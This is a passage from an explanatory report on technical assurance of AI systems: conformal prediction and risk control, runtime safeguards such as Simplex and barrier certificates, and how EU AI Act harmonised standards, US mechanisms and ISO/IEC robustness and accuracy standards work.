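This list has at least a 90% chance of containing the true diagnosis. If the new patient is no different in kind from the other 99, the new patient's still unknown score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked from smallest to largest. The list misses the true diagnosis only if that score is larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99, which would put it in places 91 to 100. The chance of that is 10 in 100, or less if some scores are tied. With *n* calibration cases and a permitted error rate *e*, the hospital would take the score in place (*n* + 1)(1 − *e*),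 rounded up.

The argument assumes that the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. The argument assumes nothing about the model, so even a useless one will reach 90% coverage, but only with very long lists. A regulator should therefore ask for the average length of the lists as well as their coverage.

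Coverage of 90% is an average, and it can hide large differences between groups of patients. If the lists cover 95% of cases in a group that makes up 80% of patients, and only 70% of cases among everyone else, the average is still 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple score used here tends to cover hard groups too little and easy ones too much. The hospital can calibrate separately for each group if it has enough cases from each, but no method can guarantee 90% for every individual patient without further assumptions about the data.

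The average is also taken over the possible sets of calibration cases. A hospital that happens to draw 99 easy cases will set its cut-off too low. With 99 cases, there is about a 6% chance that a particular hospital's system will have long-run coverage below 85%. Coverage typically varies by 3 points between calibration sets of 99 cases, and by about 1 point between sets of 999. Meeting a rule that requires 90% coverage from each product, not just on average across products, takes a larger calibration set or a stricter cut-off.

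The guarantee no longer holds when the population changes. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner that produces images the model handles poorly, and a quarter of the true diagnoses now score above 0.8. Coverage falls to 75%, and the hospital cannot tell this from the lists. If it knows how its mix of patients has changed, it can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Otherwise it has to keep collecting confirmed diagnoses and recalculating the cut-off. It must also recalculate after every update to the model, although it can reuse the old X-rays if the developer has not trained on them. The coverage guarantee also fails if an attacker picks the hardest cases, because this breaks exchangeability completely, but a smoothing certificate still holds.

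The guarantee in a robustness certificate can also hold on average over inputs instead of for each one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates of this kind, which take less computation than per-input ones.

### Conformal risk control

Many errors are matters of degree. Software that outlines polyps in images of the gut, for example, may find most of a polyp but miss its edge. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to any loss that has a known maximum and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. In the polyp example, the loss is the share of polyp pixels that the software misses, and the software becomes more cautious by marking more pixels.

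Let *λ* be the level of caution, *L*ᵢ(*λ*) the loss on calibration case *i*, *B* the largest possible loss and *r* the permitted average. The provider chooses the smallest *λ* for which

(*L*₁(*λ*) + … + *L*ₙ(*λ*) + *B*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *r*

The extra *B* allows for the largest possible loss on the new case. If all *n* + 1 cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new one is at most *r*. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the software may miss an average of at most 9.91% on the calibration images. When Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of their data, the average loss on new images was 9.87%.

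The limit applies to the average, not to each image. Software that finds nine polyps completely and overlooks the tenth also misses 10% on average, and for the tenth patient that could mean an undetected cancer. A regulator might prefer to limit how often the software misses more than half of a polyp, which the method can also do.

The same technique can work for language models. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to control an error based on the F1 score, which measures how well the words of an answer match those of a reference answer. The discharge-letter software could flag doubtful medication lines for a doctor, and the loss would be the share of a letter's wrong lines that it fails to flag. With 500 calibration letters and a limit of 5%, the average loss on those letters could be at most 4.81%.

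A doctor may care more about the share of unflagged lines that are wrong, but that share can rise as the software flags more lines. If one of ten lines is wrong and the software flags five correct ones, that share rises from 10% to 20%. The 2022 theorem does not cover losses that can rise in this way, and their true average can exceed the limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extend the theory to them.

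### Runtime safeguards

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce safeguards that watch an unverified controller, human or machine, and step in only when necessary. The F-16's system had to detect that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, but it did not have to predict what the pilot would do.

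The classic design for a runtime safeguard is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. Lui Sha explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with the example of sorting a list. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts the list, while a small, verified checker stops it from adding or altering items and confirms that the result is in order. If the fast program fails the check or runs out of time, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct however badly the fast program behaves.

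A vehicle's monitor can check whether the backup controller could still recover after a command, although it often cannot determine whether the command is the right one. A car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles per hour has not crashed, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the car inside a safe set, the states from which the backup can always avoid a crash.

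A barrier certificate proves that a system never leaves such a set. Suppose a learned program controls the speed of the invented car from the first section, and an obstacle lies at distance *d*. The spare distance is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*

where *v* is the speed, *a* is the strongest braking available, and the delay before the brakes act is ignored for simplicity. The safe set contains every state in which *h* is zero or more. The barrier condition is

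d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*

for some positive constant *k*. It lets the spare distance shrink, but more slowly the less of it is left. If *h* starts at *h*₀, it is never less than *h*₀e^(−*kt*), which never reaches zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the general theorem and add a practical benefit: if noise pushes the system slightly outside the safe set, a controller that obeys the condition brings it back.

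For the car, the condition limits the acceleration to *a*(*kh*/*v* − 1). At 10 metres per second, with *a* = 8 metres per second squared and *k* = 1 per second, the car needs 6.25 metres to stop. With 10 metres to spare beyond that, it may hold its speed but not accelerate. With 5 metres to spare, it must brake at 4 metres per second squared or more, and with none it must brake fully. A safety filter passes on the learned program's command if it is within the limit and otherwise substitutes the closest command within the limit.

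Shielding applies the idea to systems that choose among separate actions. In Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues' *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a program starts from a safety rule and a model of the environment, and works out in advance every state from which the environment could force a violation. During and after training, the resulting shield either gives the learning system a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice. The model can be rough, but it must include everything the real environment might do. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates shields with a user-set risk threshold for environments with chance events, such as slipping on a floor beside lava.

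### What still needs proof

The barrier argument does not depend on how the learned program chose its command, so the guarantee holds for any program, including a badly trained one. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification gets no harder as the learned part becomes more complex, and that the maker need not repeat it after an update. Test mileage, strictly speaking, has to start again from zero after an update. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such safeguards to complement the maker's testing and verification before release.

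According to Sha, the maker must prove that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the monitor or the backup, that both run in time, and that the backup works despite those faults. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof of the backup with checks during operation. They prove that simulated groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks then avoid collisions, even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

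The monitor's model of the plant (the machine under control and its surroundings) also has to be right. If a wet road limits the car's braking to 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. A monitor set to assume 8 metres per second squared may wait until 6.25 metres are left, and the car will then hit the obstacle at about 25 km/h. The maker can assume the worst road instead, but then the car will brake early on dry roads. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances the guarantee holds for a somewhat larger set of states than the intended one, so the designer needs to leave a margin.

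The monitor also needs an estimate of the obstacle's position, which may depend on another neural network. For this reason, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the architecture from control to perception.

Sha describes a pump that lets patients release their own morphine and has to be safe whatever they do. A dose limit is easy to specify and enforce. For some other tasks, nobody can write down the safe set. A monitor for discharge letters could also block any dose above the permitted maximum, but there is no formula for checking whether the letter names the right drug for the patient.

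### What a provider could promise a regulator

| Mechanism | Possible promise | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | No change smaller than *R* alters the label of this image, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong | Enough noisy copies, and a threat measured by the same distance |
| Conformal prediction | The list contains the right answer in at least 90% of cases on average | New cases exchangeable with the calibration cases |
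| Conformal risk control | The software misses at most 10% of polyp tissue on average | Exchangeability, and a loss that never rises with caution |
| Runtime safeguard | The car stays in the safe set whatever the learned program commands | Correct sensors and plant model, and a verified monitor and backup |

Only the safeguard's guarantee carries over to a retrained network without new evidence about that network. A regulator should ask for this guarantee first when a machine has well-understood physics and a safe fallback. It doesn't ensure that the machine is useful, because a car that never moves also stays in the safe set. The regulator therefore still needs a performance test like NHTSA's checks for needless braking. Conformal prediction suits work that is handed to a person, such as a doctor, who can choose from a short list. Smoothing is worth its drawbacks mainly where someone may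 tamper with the input. Regulators could use ISO/IEC 24029-3, an international standard on statistical methods for assessing neural networks, as a reference for this kind of evidence.

A provider can also combine mechanisms, for example by using conformal prediction to give a range for the distance to a pedestrian and having the safeguard use the low end of it. But a guarantee about each estimate still allows frequent errors when a system makes many of them. At ten estimates a second and 99.9% coverage, the true distance would fall outside the range once every 100 seconds on average. Successive camera frames are also far from exchangeable, so the errors may come in runs when the car is approaching a pedestrian the network detects poorly. For such a system, the regulator should ask for a failure rate per hour of driving, with evidence gathered over whole journeys.

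## The case for technical standards: how a voluntary document gains legal effect

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The Act does not define an appropriate level or specify whether a benchmark score, a robustness certificate or a proof would show that a system has reached it. Lawmakers left most of these details to technical standards.

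For toys, machines and other products, EU law has long set the required result, while a standard describes a repeatable way to achieve and demonstrate it. *AI standardisation*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, argues that this division lets the technical details keep up with the state of the art.

Bisconti and Galisai argue that without standards, each provider (the Act's term for a company that puts an AI system on the market) would have to invent its own way to prove its system is adequate. Suppose one maker of hiring software tests it on reworded CVs and another tests it on CVs with missing pages. An assessor would have to judge two unfamiliar methods and could not compare the results. With a shared standard, both makers could run the same families of tests and report the results in the same format, with confidence intervals.

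The Commission adds that standards help small companies compete, and CEN-CENELEC says they provide legal certainty. All of these advocates have a stake in the system. The Commission orders the standards, CEN-CENELEC publishes them, and Bisconti belongs to the committee that drafts them. They argue from comparability and cost, and offer little evidence that products built to such standards cause less harm.

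The case for technical standards is stronger for test methods than for thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai accept that a horizontal standard, one meant for every sector, cannot set a meaningful error rate for all of them. They propose that it define the tests and that sector standards set the thresholds. A standard for clinical software, for example, could take a general robustness test and add a minimum detection rate for a given disease. On accuracy, the Commission similarly asks for standards that require providers to choose, declare and reliably measure their own metrics and levels. It wants standards to set levels for particular kinds of system only "where justified".

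### From request to citation

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission, which the standards organisations may accept or refuse. The current request for AI, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Where applicable, the standards must include testing procedures and criteria that an outsider can verify objectively.

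JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standard. Its members come from more than 20 countries and include companies, researchers and consumer groups. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the text. Verbs in the standard have fixed meanings: "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A provider can therefore ignore every recommendation and still conform to the standard.

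National standards bodies put the draft out for public enquiry, where any interested party can comment. The committee revises the text, and the national bodies normally approve or reject it in a formal vote.

Each standard has an Annex Z, which maps its clauses to articles of the Act. If the standard covers an article only partly, the drafters must state in the annex what is missing. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping. Bisconti and Galisai want the mapping to be precise clause by clause, because a vague one weakens the presumption of conformity and makes litigation more likely.

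Finally, the Commission assesses the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Without that citation, the standard creates no presumption of conformity, however many companies use it.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to reach this stage. The dates below come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, and from *prEN 18286* and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), two catalogue entries by iTeh Standards, which sells standards.

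| Stage | Date for EN 18286 |
|---|---|
| First Commission request | May 2023 |
| Replacement request | June 2025 |
| Start of public enquiry | 30 October 2025 |
| Close of formal vote | 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption by CEN-CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Legal effect after citation | 14 October 2026 |

The whole process took nearly three and a half years.

### What the presumption changes

If a company sells software for ranking job applicants and follows a cited standard on data quality, authorities must presume that the software meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, the burden of disproving conformity then lies with the authorities. They can do so, for example, by showing that the training data leave out older applicants.

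The company may also use its own method, but it then has to show that the method is good enough for each requirement. That could suit a maker with an unusual product or a better test. Small companies will probably find it too expensive, so a voluntary standard can become almost compulsory in practice.

The presumption of conformity may not extend to everything a standard covers. The original provision, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, applies it to the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties for general-purpose models. Quality management is a separate provider duty under Article 17, so the presumption may not cover it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard will give companies a clearer route to demonstrating conformity with that article. A provider who expects EN 18286 to reverse the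 burden of proof should first check the terms of the decision that cites it.

Standards also affect who carries out the conformity assessment. A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards or common specifications fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
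| Biometrics, without them | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law names |

Under the rules for biometrics in the European Commission's *Article 43*, following a standard can spare providers an outside assessment, which gives them a practical reason to follow one. For hiring software, the provider declares conformity "on its sole responsibility", according to the Act's annex on internal control, which INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure* reproduces. No outsider has to examine the evidence before the software goes on sale, so if the standard is vague, the provider can settle doubtful points in its own favour.

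### The AI Act timetable

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was law, and set a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies reported significant delays in September 2024. In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one that matched the final text of the Act. The Council of the EU's committee slides, *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give the new deadline as August 2026, the month the first high-risk duties were due to start. The slides attribute the delay to the novelty of the subject, the time needed for consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard.

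In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work with two exceptional measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the formal vote if its public enquiry was positive. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Commission would assess drafts before the enquiry, which should reveal conflicts with the Act earlier.

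When CEN-CENELEC skips the formal vote, comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next version. If an expert points out during the enquiry that a robustness test is too easy, CEN-CENELEC could still publish the test unchanged. Providers could then rely on it unless the Commission refused to cite the standard or restricted the citation. EN 18286, however, passed a formal vote, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026).

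Even with these measures, most of the standards were not ready for August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. Its preamble cites late standards and guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities, as reasons. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of 12 months.

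The Commission had wanted the countdown to the duties to begin only once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council rejected this plan in favour of fixed dates. Standards committees therefore cannot delay the duties indefinitely by working slowly, but the duties will start even if some standards are missing.

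The postponement will also have effects after 2027, because a provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the duties start may keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Hiring software launched in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years, although frequent updates make this less likely.

By July 2026, drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were in public enquiry, and Danish Standards expected drafts on bias and data quality to follow in September. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, leaving little room for further delay. In late November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in the drafting.

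Makers of regulated products may also have to follow one set of standards for the AI Act and another for their sector's law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Commission must now request unified standards covering both. For machinery, the EU will instead write the AI requirements into the machinery law. Until that law has AI standards of its own, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

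### Common specifications

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write technical requirements itself, called common specifications, if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, including one that does too little to protect fundamental rights. It can do so only if there is also no suitable standard already cited or expected within a reasonable time. Common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard.

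A provider may depart from the common specifications but must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. When a harmonised standard is later cited in the Official Journal, the Commission must repeal the specifications that cover the same requirements.

Common specifications can include thresholds, as in 2022, when the Commission set minimum accuracy figures for certain high-risk diagnostic tests, such as those for HIV. Similar figures for AI would be easiest to write for a narrow task with an agreed test. For general requirements such as human oversight, Commission officials would face the same technical difficulties as the committee, with fewer engineers to help. Common specifications are therefore more useful as a fallback for filling a specific gap before December 2027 than for replacing the whole programme.

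### How standards gain legal effect in the United States

American law has no general presumption of conformity. A 1995 federal law tells agencies to use voluntary standards where practical, and they do so in several ways.

The most forceful way to give a voluntary standard legal effect is incorporation by reference. An agency names a particular edition of the standard in a regulation, and companies must then follow it like the rest of the rule. NHTSA did this for the emergency-brake tests described in the first section, whose pedestrian mannequins must match a 2018 ISO standard for test targets. A newer edition has no legal effect until the agency amends its rule. This keeps the requirements stable for carmakers, but it can also keep an outdated test in force.

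The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a softer approach to medical devices by publishing a list of standards that it recognises, in whole or in part. The list includes IEC 62304, which covers how companies develop and maintain medical software. A manufacturer that declares conformity to a listed standard may then submit less test data on what the standard covers. It can instead choose another method and submit other evidence. This resembles the European presumption, except that the FDA reviews many devices before they go on sale, whereas a European provider of hiring software declares its own conformity.

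Governments can also write standards into their AI purchasing contracts. Cloud companies that want to serve federal agencies, for instance, generally have to meet security controls published by NIST. A company can avoid such terms by not selling to the government, but a large buyer can also influence the products other customers use.

Some state laws reward companies for following a recognised framework. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a comparable one. California's law on the most advanced models, which took effect the same month, requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards but does not prescribe a particular one. Both laws encourage good risk management, but neither sets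 a performance threshold.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the EU relies for now on a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter is for models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

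The Act itself obliges providers of these models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. The Code describes in more detail what signatories should do:

- They evaluate each model for specified risks, including help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.
- They use methods suited to the risk, such as benchmarks, red teaming or studies of how much the model helps people carry out a dangerous task.
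- They check that the tests measure what they claim to measure, that the results apply outside the test and that others could reproduce them.
- They try to draw out the model's full abilities, with tools and effort comparable to those of a realistic attacker.
- They bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

Drawing out a model's full abilities matters because a weak scaffold could make a dangerous model look harmless. The Code still leaves the most important threshold to providers, who define the levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. They explain these choices in a safety framework and report their results to the Commission's AI Office. They must also assign responsibility for risk within the company. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides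 this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

A provider can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not create a presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard for general-purpose models would create one, but the current standardisation request does not include such a standard. Companies that do not sign the Code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show compliance by other adequate means. The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that EU and national authorities began enforcing the Act on that date.

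### The White House Accord

The US government has also turned to voluntary commitments for the most advanced AI. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*, so the accord is not limited to systems that surpass humans.

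*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors might check, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

The accord has no counterpart to citation in the Official Journal, and breaking a voluntary commitment is not in itself illegal. The standards could gain legal force later if an agency incorporated them into a regulation or a government buyer wrote them into contracts. Even then, they would concern internal controls, so an auditor could confirm that a company tests its models and records incidents without establishing that any model performs well enough.

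## What the AI standards written so far require

The AI standards written so far set out how a provider should test a system and what it must record, but they let the provider choose the passing score. This is true of the documents on mathematical proof, statistical tests, accuracy metrics, quality management and risk management. Several are still drafts. The European work on accuracy and robustness, the subjects closest to a performance expectation, moved into two new projects in August 2026.

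### Proving robustness: ISO/IEC 24029-2

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in August 2023, sets out a methodology for proving that a neural network is robust (ISO/IEC, 2023). A provider who follows it builds a model that captures every possible behaviour of the network, states the requirement mathematically and then applies a formal method. The standard covers solvers, abstract interpretation, model checking (searching through the states a system can enter) and reachability analysis (working out where a system could end up as it acts on its surroundings). The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

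The provider first has to describe the domain, meaning the set of inputs the network may receive, and "shall" use clearly defined attributes to do so. In one of the standard's examples, a system that captures faces needs them to be at least 40 by 40 pixels and typically more than 70% visible. The standard only recommends ("should") that training data be representative of real use.

A requirement can then concern any of four properties, illustrated here with the invented emergency brake:

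- *Stability* is how far the output stays the same when the input changes. The network might have to keep reporting a pedestrian when the image is noisy.
- *Sensitivity* is how much the output varies. A noisy image might be allowed to shift the estimated distance to the pedestrian by half a metre at most.
- *Relevance* ranks the inputs by their influence on the output. The pixels that show the pedestrian might have to count for more than those that show the sky.
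- *Reachability* is whether an AI agent can get into certain states. The car might have to be unable to reach the pedestrian while still moving.

To prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs, the provider "shall" express a stability property. The maker of the brake could write the whole requirement like this:

1. *Domain.* Daylight images from the front camera, each with one pedestrian who is at least 80 pixels tall and at least 70% visible.
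2. *Change.* Every pixel value may rise or fall by up to 2 of the 255 brightness steps.
3. *Property.* The network reports a pedestrian in every changed version of the image.
4. *Acceptance.* A verifier proves the property for at least 95% of 1,000 test images.

ISO/IEC calls this the closed form of a stability property, which has a yes-or-no answer for each image. In the open form, the answer is the largest set of changes that leaves the output the same. For one image that might be 3 brightness steps, which helps an engineer compare designs but does not by itself determine whether the product passes.

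Suppose the verifier proves the property for 940 of 1,000 images, finds counterexamples for 35 and reaches no conclusion on 25. The network scores 94.0% and fails. If the maker had left the inconclusive cases out of the total, it could have reported 96.4% and a pass. The acceptance line therefore has to specify how inconclusive results count.

The maker chose every figure in the requirement, including the 80 pixels and the 95%. ISO/IEC's example of a closed question, "is the variation under this threshold?", gives no value for the threshold.

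### Testing robustness: the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3

The companion document on statistical methods, ISO/IEC 24029-3, is further from completion. The draft is dated 8 December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and the British standards body's catalogue lists it as a draft for comment as of 2 February 2026 (BSI, 2026). It can change without notice, and a provider may not yet refer to it as an international standard.

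The draft describes five ways to assess robustness:

| Method | What the provider measures | When the system counts as robust |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The difference between scores in expected and unexpected conditions | The drop is below a threshold |
| Targeted tests | The share of tests in which a planned change breaks the expected behaviour | The failure rate is below a threshold |
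| Statistical reliability engineering | The estimated probability that a change within a stated range violates the property | The violation probability is below a critical value |
| Separability | An estimate of the smallest change that could alter the output | No verdict, only a comparison between models |
| Curvature | How strongly the network's set of outputs curves | No verdict, only a comparison between models |

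One of the draft's examples for out-of-domain robustness is a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany. Suppose it gets 94% of words right for speakers from Germany and 87% for Austrians, a performance drop of 7 points. The system counts as robust to Austrian German if the provider set a threshold of 10 points, but not if it set 5. A rival that falls from 70% to 66% would look more robust because its drop is smaller, although it gets more words wrong for both groups. A regulator who relies on performance drop therefore also needs to set a minimum score.

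To measure a failure rate, the provider changes each test input in a planned way and counts how often the system responds wrongly. The provider might swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors and check that the output stays the same. If the system rates the mood of a review's writer, the provider might add a cheerful phrase and check that the system does not become much less confident that the mood is positive. These tests take little work because nobody has to supply the right answers, but a system that gives the same wrong answer with and without the typing error still passes.

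Some failures are too rare to show up in an ordinary sample. To estimate their probability, a tester can use multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one changed input in a million causes a failure, the tester might define six stages leading to it, each reached from the previous one about one time in ten, and estimate the probability of each stage separately. This can take thousands of runs instead of millions. ISO/IEC acknowledges that these methods, unlike some formal methods, are not sound. They can find counterexamples, but a low estimate does not prove that none exist.

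For the three methods that give a verdict, the provider must set a threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the use and existing good practice, and justify it in writing. If the measured figure is below the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust" for the property assessed. A provider that allowed the speech recogniser a 30-point drop could declare it robust after a drop of 29 points. An assessor could challenge the justification, but the draft gives no figure to compare the threshold with.

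Setting the threshold in advance stops a provider from choosing it to fit the final result. The protection is only partial, because a provider may wait to set the threshold until development, when it has measured baseline performance and has a good idea of what the network can achieve.

The rule also makes no allowance for sampling error when comparing the measured figure with the threshold. If the threshold is 5%, a system passes with 4 failures in 100 tests, although its true failure rate could be as high as about 9% at 95% confidence.

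The draft is more demanding about what to test and how often. The provider must check each part of the domain against its threshold, and must test changes separately and, where possible, in meaningful combinations. For a car's camera, that could mean testing in rain, in darkness, and in rain in the dark. After release, the provider must regularly collect data from actual use and repeat the assessment with the same thresholds, more often for riskier systems. If the network keeps learning, the provider must assess each new version on the earlier data as well as the new. These duties would solve much of the problem of outdated evidence, provided the original threshold was good.

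### Measuring accuracy: TS 4213 and prEN 18281

Robustness tests depend on a measure of performance. For systems that sort inputs into categories, the draft of 24029-3 refers providers to ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification from 2022. Its metrics include *precision* and *recall*. For a system that detects pedestrians, precision is the share of reported pedestrians who are really there, and recall is the share of real pedestrians that the system reports. The F1 score combines the two.

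CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18281* (2026), a draft from March, does the same for computer vision. It defines about forty metrics, most of them with a formula, and explains which ones suit which task. It relies on 4213 for the basic metrics, but lists the 2022 edition among the documents it depends on while citing clauses from a newer, undated edition.

Several of its rules prevent misleading scores. If only 50 of 1,000 images contain a pedestrian, a program that never reports one is right 95% of the time. The draft requires evaluators to correct for such imbalance, for example with balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each category. The program would then score 50%, the average of 100% on images without a pedestrian and 0% on images with one.

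Other rules concern settings that can change a score even when the system stays the same. For example, an object detector draws a box around each pedestrian, and the evaluator has to decide how closely each box must match the correct one. The usual measure is the area where the two boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size shifted sideways by a third of its width scores 0.5, the typical cut-off.

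Suppose there are 100 pedestrians and the detector draws 100 boxes, of which 90 reach a fit of 0.5 and 60 reach 0.75. The draft's detection accuracy divides the correct boxes by the sum of correct boxes, missed pedestrians and false boxes. That gives 90/110, or 82%, with a cut-off of 0.5, and 60/140, or 43%, with a cut-off of 0.75. A rule that demands "80% detection accuracy" therefore means little without a specified cut-off.

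Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, similarly depends on how many bins the evaluator uses. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps across bins. If a model is 60% confident in half its predictions and 100% confident in the rest, but is right 80% of the time in both halves, a single bin gives an error of zero because average confidence and accuracy are both 80%. Ten bins separate the two halves and give an error of 20 points. The draft therefore requires evaluators to state the number of bins.

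prEN 18281 does not set acceptable scores. It is meant to include information on typical values for each task, but only as background. CEN-CENELEC warns that the metrics measure performance at one point in time and do not on their own guarantee stable performance in every setting. Unlike the drafts on quality and risk management, prEN 18281 has no annex that maps its clauses to the AI Act, so it would probably support other standards rather than create a presumption of conformity itself.

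### What became of the draft on accuracy and robustness

Part 2 of EN 18229, a series on trustworthy AI, was the European standard meant to cover accuracy and robustness directly. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry from the German standards body, described its original scope as high-level horizontal requirements and a method for adapting them to particular domains and applications. According to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, the Serbian entry for the draft, the comment period closed on 6 January 2026.

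JTC 21 then divided the series differently:

| Part of EN 18229 | Earlier subject | New subject | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging | Sent to public enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| 4 | None | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
| 5 | None | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026 |

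CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) gives the new scope of Part 1, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives that of Part 2. Some catalogues and other standards are out of date. DIN still lists Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", although the summary below it describes transparency. Both prEN 18281 and the October 2025 draft on quality management direct readers to Part 2 for matters that now belong in Parts 4 and 5.

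The reorganisation leaves little time. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its public enquiry to legal effect. At that pace, the enquiries on the accuracy and robustness parts would have to start by 18 December 2026 for both to take legal effect by 2 December 2027, when the duties for hiring software and similar systems begin. JTC 21 could save time by skipping the formal vote. If the two parts are late and the Commission does not issue common specifications instead, providers will have to justify their own methods for accuracy and robustness.

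### Quality and risk management: EN 18286 and prEN 18228

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only document in this group with legal effect in the EU so far. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The Greek standards body ELOT put the October 2025 draft online, though the final text may differ in places. The draft requires a provider to turn the law's general duties into requirements for its own system that are complete, unambiguous, free of conflicts and possible to check. The provider must then write test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures for acceptance of test results". Testers must be able to reproduce the tests, and the provider must finish validation before release, even for modifications that are not substantial.

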